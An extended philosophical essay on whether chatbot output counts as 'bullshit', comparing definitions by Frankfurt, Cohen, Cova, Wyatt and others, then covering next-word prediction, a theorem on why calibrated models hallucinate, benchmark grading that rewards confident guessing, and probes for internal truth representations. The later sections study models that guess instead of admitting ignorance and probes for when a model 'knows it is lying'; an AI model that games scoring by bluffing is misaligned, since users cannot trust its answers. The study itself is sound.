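Fisher and Mallory try to make sense of chatbot talk without a mind behind it. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that the charge that chatbots bullshit fails even on the Glasgow philosophers' own terms, because it has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. In his summary for a wider audience, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), he attributes the problem to a missing motive. Frankfurt was worried about people who pursue an ulterior purpose without regard for truth. Actors rehearsing a script and people singing along to a song are also indifferent to whether their words are true, but they are hardly bullshitting. Routledge thinks that the concept of bullshit loses its moral force without the motive, and that chatbots have no motive that threatens the truth.

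The actor and the singer show that indifference to truth alone is too broad a criterion for bullshit, but they don't show that the missing criterion is a motive. People take chatbot answers, unlike lyrics, as reports of how things are. A better test case would be someone who answers strangers' questions at random, while appearing sincere and for no reason. Many people would call that bullshit, although it is harder to say what his motive is.

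Routledge also rejects the implication that everything ChatGPT produces is bullshit. He compares a language model to a compass, which responds only to the earth's magnetic field but still helps us find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training data and later adjustments. He thinks it is misleading to call such a system indifferent to truth.

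A compass has no concern for where north is, but its reading still depends on where north is. If indifference means a lack of concern, the compass is indifferent too, so the comparison is no objection to calling a language model indifferent to truth. Theוcomparison is a good objection if indifference means that the facts make no difference to what the system produces, but only where the likely wording is also true. A compass is of little use near the magnetic pole, and ChatGPT seems to have been similarly unreliable on the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, because few people had written about it.

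Hicks, Humphries and Slater do not seem to have replied to Routledge in print. They would probably repeat that ChatGPT can be accurate without aiming to be. They also hold that its function is to produce text that sounds right. Routledge draws on two theories of function. For the philosopher Larry Wright, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tie an artefact's function to a plan for using it, which designers pass on to users and have good reason to think will work.

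Neither theory obviously supports the claim that a chatbot's function is merely to sound right, because on both theories the function depends on the particular model and its uses. On Wright's theory, if some of a model's settings survived training because they led to correct answers, then giving correct answers is part of its function. On the theory of Houkes and Vermaas, one chatbot can have several functions, since people use it both to write stories and to look things up. But looking up obscure facts is a proper function only if someone has good reason to think that the chatbot can do it.

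*The Polite Liar* (2025) explicitly argues the functional version of the charge, that any system whose reward ignores truth is already bullshitting, regardless of intent. But a reward that ignores truth doesn't necessarily make its recipient ignore it too. A salesman may be scrupulous even though he earns the same commission whether or not his pitch is honest. A model has no scruples, but training it to please its raters can still make it more accurate if they know the subject and dislike errors.

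Other writers are less concerned that the model lacks a mind. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* is more cautious and calls the output "bullshit-like". It ascribes no attitudes to the model and claims only that the model causes the same practical problem as a bullshitter, because the usual signs that someone is tracking the truth become unreliable.

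Part of the dispute is about how the word affects students. Times Higher Education reported in 2024 that Hicks hoped it might dissuade them from using ChatGPT. Routledge thinks it encourages bans that are bound to fail and shuts down discussion of why students turn to chatbots. He cites a 2025 survey in which 88 per cent of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53 per cent a year earlier, and a study at the University of Reading in which 94 per cent of AI-written coursework went undetected. He would rather teach students to question the output, using narrower terms such as "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanations. *Cut the Bullshit* takes the other side and objects to comparing critics of AI in teaching to Plato worrying about the invention of writing. Routledge's figures are good evidence that bans are hard to enforce, but they don't show how students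 react to the word "bullshit". The word could also be accurate even if it is unhelpful in a classroom.

### Which charges need a mind?

Bullshit in Frankfurt's original sense requires a mind, because the bullshitter hides what he is up to. Hard bullshit requires one for the same reason, though the mind can be a student's or a company's instead of the chatbot's. Soft bullshit requires a speaker, even though it seems not to require a mind. If speaking takes intentions, as Grice thought, a mindless chatbot cannot produce soft bullshit either.

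Fisher's mindless bullshitting doesn't require a mind, and neither does truth-indifference, because it isn't an attitude. Both apply only to text that people can take as a claim about the world, so they don't apply to the wind or the teapot. But a model can have one without the other. If a model has a useless checker that approves everything, it arguably isn't bullshitting by Fisher's definition, but its answers may depend on the facts no more than they would without the checker. A model without any checker may be bullshitting by her definition when it names the capital of France, even if training has made that answer depend quite reliably on the truth. For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, this dependence matters more than whether the model has a checking stage, and we can test for it without settling whether the model has a mind.

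## Do other definitions of bullshit fit machine text better?

Frankfurt, the Glasgow philosophers and Fisher disagree about whether bullshit needs a mind behind it, but they all judge a statement by how it was produced. Their definitions are process-based. Under an output-based definition, a text is bullshit if it has certain flaws, no matter who or what wrote it. This may seem the natural choice for machines, because hardly anyone who reads a chatbot's answer can see how it was produced. The two kinds of definition can give different verdicts on the same text, since a bad process can produce a true answer and an honest one can produce rubbish.

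In *Deeper into Bullshit*, the political philosopher Cohen drew this distinction and then found a similar one in the Oxford English Dictionary, which gives two senses of the noun: "nonsense, rubbish" and "trivial or insincere talk or writing". He placed Frankfurt's bullshit under the second sense because insincerity, unlike nonsense, depends on the speaker's state of mind. Cohen accepted that Frankfurt had described an interesting kind of bullshit, found in everyday life, but thought he had overlooked another kind, common in universities, which sincere people can produce.

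### Text that nobody can make clear

As an example, Cohen quotes a sentence about dialectic by the French Marxist Etienne Balibar. He says it sounds good on a quick reading but turns out to be a paradigm of bullshit when read slowly. Yet he knew Balibar to be an honest thinker. He thought the sentence's fault was that it was unclarifiable, meaning that it was obscure and could not be made clear without becoming a different statement.

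Cohen offers a partial test, which he got from a colleague: whether adding or removing a "not" makes a sentence sound any less plausible. If it doesn't, nobody has grasped what the sentence says. Good poetry might fail this test too, so Cohen adds that bullshit must also be unable to suggest worthwhile thoughts. According to Prospect, Frankfurt replied that Cohen had declined to define "clear", the word on which his whole account depends.

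This definition suits a program that strings together spiritual-sounding phrases, but it doesn't fit most of what chatbots get wrong. ChatGPT's answer about Adam Kalai's dissertation, for example, was clear, and adding a "not" to it produces a different claim, which is true. Cohen mentions other defects that can make a text bullshit, including arguments that are grossly insensitive to evidence and speculation that nobody could check. An invented dissertation title might belong with the first of these, but he says little more about them.

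Someone who doesn't care about the truth but happens to say something true has produced bullshit in Frankfurt's sense but not in Cohen's.

### Bullshitters who watch their words

Frankfurt's definition also fits some ordinary, insincere talk poorly. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, retells a case from the philosopher Thomas Carson. Someone asks a politician whether she would nominate Supreme Court justices who support *Roe v. Wade*, which had established a right to abortion in the United States. She opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose voters who support that right, so she answers that there are many things to consider, that the Court is a venerable institution, and that she would choose somebody with an outstanding legal mind. She takes care to say nothing false, for fear of being caught. Carson concludes that a bullshitter can care a good deal about the truth of what she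 says.

Briciu notes that other philosophers have different intuitions about whether evasive answers like this are bullshit, and that some disputes over definitions may stay unresolved as long as those intuitions differ. But such answers are relevant to chatbots whatever we call them. Suppose you ask a chatbot whether you can take two particular medicines together, and it answers that interactions depend on many factors, that the dose matters, and that a pharmacist can advise you. All of this is true, so counting false statements would not reveal a problem, but you still don't know whether you can take the medicines together.

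In an earlier paper, from 2017, Stokke and Fallis accounted for evasion by defining bullshit as indifference to the progress of an inquiry rather than to the truth of a statement. They think of conversation as a joint effort to find out how things are by taking up particular questions, such as when the bus leaves. On their definition, a speaker is bullshitting about a question if she offers something as an answer without caring whether her evidence suggests it is true or false. The politician meets this condition, since she has no interest in answering the question.

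The orator who tells the story of Washington and the cherry tree also counts as bullshitting on Stokke and Fallis's 2017 account. She isn't trying to settle any question about Washington, and any other story that made her look patriotic would do. Louise, who sells umbrellas, wants her customer to accept a particular answer about the weather in Chicago that she believes is false, so on this account she is lying but not bullshitting. Their later test, which concerns a speaker's reasons, would reverse that verdict.

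This account has the advantage of applying to one question at a time. A chatbot could be bullshitting about a dissertation but not about the capital of France, which fits what we know about its answers much better than a single verdict on everything it writes. But the definition again depends on what the speaker is concerned about. If a chatbot has no concerns, it meets the condition for every question, and the advantage disappears. We could keep the advantage by asking instead whether its answer to a question would change if the evidence about that question changed.

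Cova thinks the definition is too broad even for people. He imagines Bob, who has an illness with very good and very bad days. Bob is tired of friends asking how he is, so he always says "fine" without giving it much thought. The 2017 definition counts this as bullshitting, which Cova thinks is wrong. But the label doesn't seem so strange to people who have heard the same "fine" from a friend in hospital, since the answer tells them nothing about how he is.

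### Not caring as an attitude

*Epistemic Insouciance* (Cassam, 2018) focuses more on the speaker's state of mind. It describes a vice that Cassam calls epistemic insouciance, a casual lack of concern about whether one's beliefs have any basis in reality or adequate support from the evidence. Cassam sees it in replies like one the minister Michael Gove gave shortly before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. When an interviewer pressed him to admit that most experts disagreed with him about the economic benefits of leaving, Gove replied that the people of the country "have had enough of experts".

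Bullshit is the main product of this vice, but not the only one. An insouciant person may also refuse to look at the evidence, and refusing isn't bullshitting. Some insouciant people feel contempt for the facts, while others are too lazy to look them up. Cassam holds that in either case, not caring feels like something. He compares indifference to numbness, which is both a feeling and an absence of feeling.

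If that is right, a chatbot without feelings can't be insouciant, which supports the critics who think indifference requires an attitude. But the people who use or release the chatbot can be. A lawyer who files whatever the program writes may be insouciant about whether the cases exist, and so may a company that releases a product without finding out how often it invents cases. Cassam's idea is more useful for explaining how bad text reaches a reader than for deciding which of a chatbot's sentences are bad.

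### Sardines in oil

Cova's own definition starts from a cartoon by the French artist Gotlib. A man in a restaurant orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and the waiter brings him sardines in oil. The name is bullshit, but it is also loosely true, because whoever wrote the menu wanted the names to match the food and would never have given this one to venison. Similarly, a student who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet may write on his CV that he was responsible for "data management, integration and integrity", choosing his words carefully so that nobody can call him a liar.

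Frankfurt's defenders could say that these writers only want to avoid complaints and don't care about truth for its own sake. Cova answers with the example of a scientist who cares only about winning a Nobel Prize. He knows his theories must be true to win, so he checks his evidence scrupulously. It would be very strange to call his theories bullshit. A developer who rewards a model only for correct answers puts it in roughly the same position, so anyone who says the model bullshits because it doesn't care about truth for its own sake has to either say the same of the scientist or explain how the two cases differ.

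According to Cova, the menu and the CV are alike in being easy to deflate. Cova counts a claim as bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked more closely would find it much less interesting. An interesting claim answers a question that matters to us, in a surprising or illuminating way. A minimally competent person understands the terms, can spot an obvious fallacy and knows what most people around her know. Looking more closely means asking what the claim really means and checking it against easily available information. The claim may turn out to be meaningless, false, trivial, impossible to support or beside the point.

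This definition explains why we might judge two claims differently even when they were produced in the same way. Cova imagines John, who trusts television documentaries and repeats what they say. After one documentary he tells people that homeopathy can cure cancer, and after another he tells them that homeopathy doesn't work. He has been equally careless both times, so a definition based on carelessness must treat both claims alike. Cova thinks only the claim about curing cancer is bullshit. John's case challenges the Glasgow philosophers' claim that ChatGPT bullshits even when it is right.

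The definition also covers a fault that greater accuracy wouldn't fix. A chatbot that describes two months of typing as "data management" on a CV can get every fact about the job right, and the CV would still sound more impressive than it should.

However, the requirement that bullshit be easy to deflate leaves out some of the worst machine errors. Cova reasonably includes it so that a bold scientific hypothesis doesn't become bullshit because somebody disproves it after years of work. But on the same grounds, an invented drug interaction that only a pharmacologist could recognise as false might not count as bullshit, while an invented article that anyone can look up would. Cova's definition can also exclude dull falsehoods. Cova says that a cheating husband who claims to have had lunch with Bob from accounting is lying without bullshitting, since he isn't offering anything of interest. Likewise,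 a chatbot that gives the wrong page number for a real article doesn't seem to be bullshitting.

### Judging what the chatbot writes

In "Cut the crap" (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan argue that an output-based account suits language models better. They agree with the Glasgow philosophers that models produce bullshit at least some of the time. But some developers tune their models for correctness, and as Wyatt explains the argument, these models appear to track the truth. If only complete indifference to truth makes text bullshit, it is hard to explain why anything such a model writes is bullshit, even when it writes rubbish. An output-based account avoids this difficulty because the text can still suffer from "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity".

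Gunkel and Coghlan also doubt the comparison with a human bullshitter, who is at least capable of caring about the truth. If we judge only the text, we don't need the comparison. Their remaining reason is that a useful account should be selective, and Wyatt illustrates it with two cases. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five articles from the last ten years on deflationary theories of truth. The list looks right, but he searches for the articles and finds that none of them exists. In the other, he gives Claude his draft and asks it to respond like a hard-headed referee for the journal *Mind*. The report identifies significant flaws he had missed, and he improves the article. It would be natural to call the list bullshit and odd to say the same of the report, but the Glasgow definition applies to both.

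These are good reasons to doubt the Glasgow definition, but weaker reasons to give up process-based accounts altogether. Wyatt allows that a more sophisticated account might answer the points about tuning and selectivity. Fisher's definition already does some of this, since it doesn't ascribe an attitude to the model or apply to an answer that the system has assessed for truth.

Gunkel and Coghlan don't give a detailed definition, so Wyatt supplies one by simplifying Cova's. On this definition, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. Vague, trivial, misleading, irrelevant or inaccurate assertions are more likely to be bullshit because they are less likely to further those aims.

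Simplifying the definition has a drawback. Wyatt applies the simpler version to a tourist called Shane, who points at random to a line on a French menu and hears from the waiter about the Prince of the Seas. Wyatt says that this answer furthers none of Shane's aims in choosing a meal. But it tells him that the dish comes from the sea, which would be useful if he couldn't stand fish. Cova's definition fits this case better because it requires only that the answer be much less interesting than it seemed.

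### When is a model bullshitting?

Even with a definition of bullshit, we still need one of bullshitting. For Cova, a bullshitter cares more about the general impression he makes than about exactly what he gets people to believe, and knows he has given no good reason for that impression. Wyatt points out that if we applied this to a language model, we would have to say that the model communicates, cares about things and is aware of them. He proposes instead that anything is bullshitting when it runs a process that produces bullshit more often than not. His human examples include speculating about a subject you know little about and writing the script for a car commercial.

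On this view, a model can bullshit without producing bullshit if its unreliable process happens to go well. A model with a reliable process can also occasionally produce bullshit without bullshitting. Wyatt imagines a model that has learned only from medical articles and has been trained to answer every question. If a user asks it when Sally Hemings, an enslaved woman in Thomas Jefferson's household, was born, the model is disposed to produce bullshit. This isn't true of a model that has plenty of material on early American history and has been trained to answer only when it has relevant information. Wyatt concludes that language models are bullshitters only in a rather weak sense.

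It is hard to decide which process a model is running. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 out of 100 general questions right but invents nearly every dissertation title. When someone asks it about Kalai's dissertation, it is answering a question, which it usually does well, and naming an obscure dissertation, which it usually does badly, so it would count as both bullshitting and not bullshitting, which is impossible. Specifying the context helps, but we still have to decide how narrowly to specify it. If we narrow it to this one answer, the success rate is either zero or 100 per cent and reflects only whether the answer was right.

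### Honest mistakes and lucky guesses

Suppose a traveller asks a stranger when the next train leaves. The stranger reads the time from the departure board, but the board is wrong and the traveller misses her train. The answer did nothing to further her inquiry, so it was bullshit by Wyatt's definition, though most people would call it a mistake. Wyatt can add that the stranger wasn't bullshitting, since departure boards are usually right, and this partly answers the objection. But the definition still counts any answer that turns out to be no help as bullshit, including a chatbot's answer that faithfully repeats a misprint in a library catalogue.

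Suppose a model has no information about Kalai's dissertation and happens to guess the right title. This could still be bullshit by Frankfurt's definition, but not by Wyatt's if the aim was to find the title, because the user now has it. Wyatt could reply that the aim was to *know* the title, and that a guess doesn't give anyone knowledge. His list of features that make bullshit more likely lends this some support, since it includes being completely fabricated. But you can't tell from a correct title that a model made it up. You would have to know how the model produced the answer, which an output-based account was supposed to let you ignore.

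### Where the verdicts part

The table applies the definitions to Wyatt's two cases. Carson has no row because his politician is a counterexample to Frankfurt, not a definition. The last row adds truth-indifference for comparison.

| Account | Invented list of articles | Useful referee report |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Bullshit only if someone is hiding indifference to truth | Bullshit only if someone is hiding indifference to truth |
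| Hicks, Humphries and Slater | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| Fisher | Bullshit, unless the system assessed the list first | Bullshit, unless the system assessed its criticisms first |
| Stokke and Fallis (2017 account) | Bullshit, if having no concerns is enough | Bullshit, if having no concerns is enough |
| Cassam | Not a product of insouciance, if the model has no attitudes | Not a product of insouciance, if the model has no attitudes |
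| Cohen | Clear, but possibly rubbish | Not bullshit |
| Cova | Bullshit, because a quick search deflates it | Not bullshit |
| Gunkel and Coghlan | Bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Wyatt | Bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Truth-indifference | Almost certainly present | Depends on whether the criticisms followed the draft |

The invented list can count as bullshit under most of the accounts, which differ mainly over the report. The Glasgow definition covers both, although the report improved the article. Someone who took "bullshit" as advice to throw the report away would have been worse off. Cohen had another reason for judging the text, which is that we can see it but not the process behind it. He thought we should avoid accusing people of not caring about the truth when they might be innocent, and similar caution seems reasonable with a program whose workings we don't understand well.

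But output-based accounts lose Frankfurt's point that a statement can be bullshit because of how it came about, however good it is. Cova still allows for true bullshit, such as the name on the menu, but only where the text appears to offer more than it does. The loss also matters for the report. Suppose Claude had written that a key term was unclear and that the author should answer an obvious objection. These criticisms fit many philosophy papers. If they happened to fit this one, the report would have been just as useful, and nothing would be wrong with it on an output-based account. But Claude might make the same two criticisms of the author's next draft when they didn't fit.

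He could find out by repairing one of the flaws and asking for a new report. If the criticism disappears when he repairs the flaw but stays when he changes something else, that is good evidence that it depended on the draft. This tests the process without anyone having to look inside the model or decide what it cares about. It can also distinguish a good report from one that was right by luck, so a process-based account doesn't have to treat everything a chatbot writes as bullshit.

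A judgment based on the output comes late. Wyatt could call the list of articles bullshit only after he had searched for them and found that they didn't exist. A reader who hasn't searched yet needs to know how likely the chatbot is to make up an article when it can't find a real one.

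## Does predicting the next word make a model indifferent to truth?

Many people who call chatbots bullshitters infer it from pretraining, in which developers train a model to predict words and not to report facts. On this view, that is enough reason to suspect that some of the articles a chatbot lists don't exist, even before looking them up.

Before each token, meaning each word or part of a word, a model in pretraining assigns a probability to everything that might come next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model to make the total penalty, called the loss, as small as possible:

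loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the text, and p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. The penalty for each token depends only on the probability the model gave it, whether or not the text is true. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of zero, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

Suppose that 100 training sentences begin "The capital of Australia is", and that 95 continue with "Canberra" and five with "Sydney". If nothing else distinguishes the sentences, the best a model can do is to give Canberra a probability of 0.95 and Sydney 0.05, for an average penalty of about 0.20. A model that gave Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 would do worse, with an average penalty of about 0.24, because its penalty on the five Sydney sentences would be larger. If 95 of the sentences named Sydney instead, the best model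 would give Sydney 0.95, even though the capital is Canberra.

### From the objective to indifference

The argument that such training makes a model indifferent to truth has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The pretraining objective does not mention truth.
2. A system is indifferent to whatever its objective does not mention.
3. So a pretrained language model is indifferent to truth.

Shah and Bender (2022) gave an early version of this argument in *Situating Search*, responding to proposals from Google to answer search queries with language models. They objected that models are trained to predict words in context and that nobody designed them to express an underlying body of information. They denied that models even make things up, because they thought any meaning in the text comes from the reader. They argued that a model cannot learn what isn't in its data, and that text on its own contains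 the form of language without the meaning. In their view, a model that got a sum right had merely happened to put together suitable strings from its training text.

Arithmetic gives a good reason to doubt the argument. A text may contain a sum, such as "347 + 589 =", that appeared in no earlier text. A model that has only stored strings will predict the next token badly, while one that has learned to add will predict it well. Training for low loss therefore favours learning to add, even though the objective doesn't include arithmetic.

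Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) make the same point about truth in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan had written that the mechanisms inside a bare language model "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of what it predicts. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that telling truth from falsehood might be very useful for predicting the next token. They give the example of an investor who cares only about her profits but still has beliefs about the firms she invests in, because she needs accurate beliefs to make money.

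Similarly, natural selection favors only reproduction, yet people and animals track the truth about many things, because those that don't tend to die young. The philosopher W. V. Quine wrote that creatures whose inductions always go wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the underlying mistake as inferring how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is.

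I think this is enough to refute the premise that a system is indifferent to whatever its objective does not mention.

 

It doesn't follow that language models track the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that some situations put little pressure on a creature to have accurate beliefs, and that misperceiving the stakes is an advantage in some strategic contests. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

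### When truth helps prediction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a very small language model to show one way in which separating true statements from false ones could help a model predict text. In their training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. If real text is like this, a page that names Sydney as Australia's capital is more likely to be wrong about Canada's too, so a model that detects the first error can better predict what follows. The small model memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Over a longer period it also learned to separate true statements from false ones, which lowered its loss.

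However, a good predictor would use this ability to predict false statements as well as true ones. It should continue an accurate encyclopedia entry accurately, and a page full of errors with more errors. Its output would then be sensitive to the truth without always being true. Like Augustine's pure liar, it would have to detect what is true in order to put errors where they belong.

The pressure to track truth should be strongest for facts that many writers state consistently and rely on when writing about other subjects. For example, people's writing about embassies, ministries and railway lines reflects the fact that Paris is the capital of France, so a model that had the wrong capital would make worse predictions about all of these.

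Next-word prediction can also reward a model for repeating popular myths. Levinstein and Herrmann found the sentence "Humans have five senses" in a dataset of scientific facts, though it is not unambiguously true. A model trained on text by people who believe this will predict their text more accurately if it expects them to say so. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a test on which models repeated common human falsehoods, and notes that we should expect this from an objective with no built-in preference for truth. A model might still learn that physiology textbooks and pub quizzes differ on the number of senses, and its answer would then depend on which of them the question resembled.

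Rare facts are hard for a model to learn because little text mentions them. Hardly anyone, for example, has written anything, true or false, about an obscure person's birthday.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and colleagues set out to show mathematically that pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true. This isn't obvious, because a model could avoid errors by only reciting its training text or by always answering "I don't know". But either would be a poor model of the language as a whole.

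Their proof relates producing statements to judging them. Imagine a test, which they call Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. We can make any language model take this test by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the theorem is:

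error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes an error, and the misclassification rate is how often it fails the test. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model produces statements with probabilities above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the source. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss.

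The intuition behind the theorem comes from the two ways the test can misclassify a statement. If an error passes, the model must give it a probability above the threshold, so it will sometimes produce that error. If a valid statement fails, the model gives it too little probability, and in a calibrated model most of the missing probability must go to errors.

Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of a person it has no information about, and it always answers with a date, giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the probability of every date falls just below it. The model therefore correctly rejects every wrong date but also rejects the right one, and because the right date makes up half the test, its misclassification rate is 50 per cent. The theorem then implies that the model must answer wrongly at least 1 − 1/364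 of the time, or about 99.7 per cent. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is almost exactly the same.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such birthdays there are using an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many others she hasn't seen at all. Similarly, the share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how often people will ask about birthdays that don't appear in it. If the share is 20 per cent, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. These needn't be the birthdays it saw once, which it may well have memorised.

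The exact bound subtracts some correction terms, which shrink as the training data grow. For a perfectly calibrated model, a 20 per cent share guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 per cent with a million training examples, and at least about 19 per cent with a billion. The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the text helps a model work them out. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often.

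A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", which the theorem allows. But people rarely write about someone's birthday unless they know the date, so "Her birthday is" is nearly always followed by a date in the training text. A good predictor will therefore supply a date even for a person it has no information about. It would have given the same range of dates whatever her real birthday was, so this is a clear case of indifference to truth.

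Not all errors have this cause. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" in ten trials. The answer is one, which anyone can work out from the question. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a poor fit between model and task, because models receive words in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models can also copy errors from their training text, a cause the theorem excludes by assuming that the text has no errors.

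That assumption limits what we can learn about truth from the mathematics. *Innovation* (2026) observes that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is whatever the source of the documents contains. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The theory explains why a model departs from its sources, but by its definition, a model that repeated a myth from them would make no error.

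### Why tests reward guessing

Developers could train a pretrained model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a date with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses will therefore score higher than the one that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

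They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when *p* is above 0.75. The table gives the average score for answers that are 60 and 80 per cent likely to be right.

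| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer 60% likely to be right | Answer 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Some exams for people already deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues want each test to state its confidence threshold, so that the best strategy on every test is to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise abstain. They want the main benchmarks to change because a few specialised hallucination tests won't outweigh the many others that reward guessing. Letting models search for information doesn't remove the problem, because benchmarks still reward guessing whenever a search finds nothing useful.

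Right-or-wrong grading is odd evidence for indifference to truth, since only correct answers score. It rewards a model for using whatever information it has to find the most likely answer, but also for giving that answer when the information is almost useless. Cova's scientist checks his theories because a false one won't win him a Nobel Prize. If he could submit a thousand theories without being penalized for the false ones, he would have much less reason to check them.

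Later work has largely accepted the argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that such grading makes guessing the best strategy, and adds that language models used as graders tend to favour longer answers and sometimes mark fluent hallucinations as correct. *Nature* has published a later study by the team, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, according to *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, a Georgia Tech news article from November 2026. The study recommends "open rubrics", which give the model the rules for scoring its answers.

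In the same article, Vempala says hallucinations are inevitable because models are calibrated to limited data. Kalai and colleagues had said in their summary for OpenAI that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Both can be right if Vempala means models that closely match their training text. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly.

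### From the objective to the finished chatbot

The training objective might still matter even if tracking truth helps a model to meet it. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas you can falsely imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant without anything being wrong. The internal states of a pretrained model are defective only if they make its predictions worse. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the text better than a true one, the model would be working as it should. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world accurately.

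This is a good reason not to credit a pretrained model with a concern for truth, but its output could still depend on the facts, as a compass reading does. When truth and likely wording conflict, the objective favours the likely wording, so if 95 of the 100 sentences name Sydney, pretraining favours Sydney.

Hofweber and colleagues also think later training can change the standard. If human raters reward truthful answers, training can select internal states because they help the model answer truthfully, and those states could then be beliefs. Whether this happens depends on the later training, so we can't tell just from knowing that a chatbot began as a next-word predictor.

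The objective also doesn't tell us how a particular model makes its predictions. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow Quine's image of bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with quite different twigs inside. Two models could predict text equally well, one by relying on familiar phrases and the other by keeping track of the facts, and they might give different answers only on a question unlike anything in their training. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that inferred beliefs generally predict a model's outputs better the more capable it is. Weak and strong models both start by learning to predict the next word, so that objective alone can't explain the difference.

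## Do models represent truth internally and use it when they speak?

Researchers can study how a model makes its predictions by looking at its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. As the model processes a sentence, it transforms a long list of these numbers for each token in a series of steps called layers. A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that receives some of the activations but not the sentence, and labels the sentence true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim.

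Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability. If we picture each list of activations as a point in space, the weights define a direction. Researchers call it a truth direction if true statements fall towards one end and false ones towards the other, as they do in a successful probe. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activations for many false statements from the average for many true ones.

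A successful probe shows that someone can tell true statements from false ones by reading a model's activations, but not whether the model itself uses the difference.

### Early probes and the word "not"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without telling them which statements were true. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If a probe gives them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, its penalty is:

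(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, and the second is small when either probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5, which favour neither answer, give 0.25. These probes answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own outputs.

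Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on statements labelled true or false in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. In tests where half of the statements were true, the probes correctly classified 71 to 83 per cent of new statements, depending on the model.

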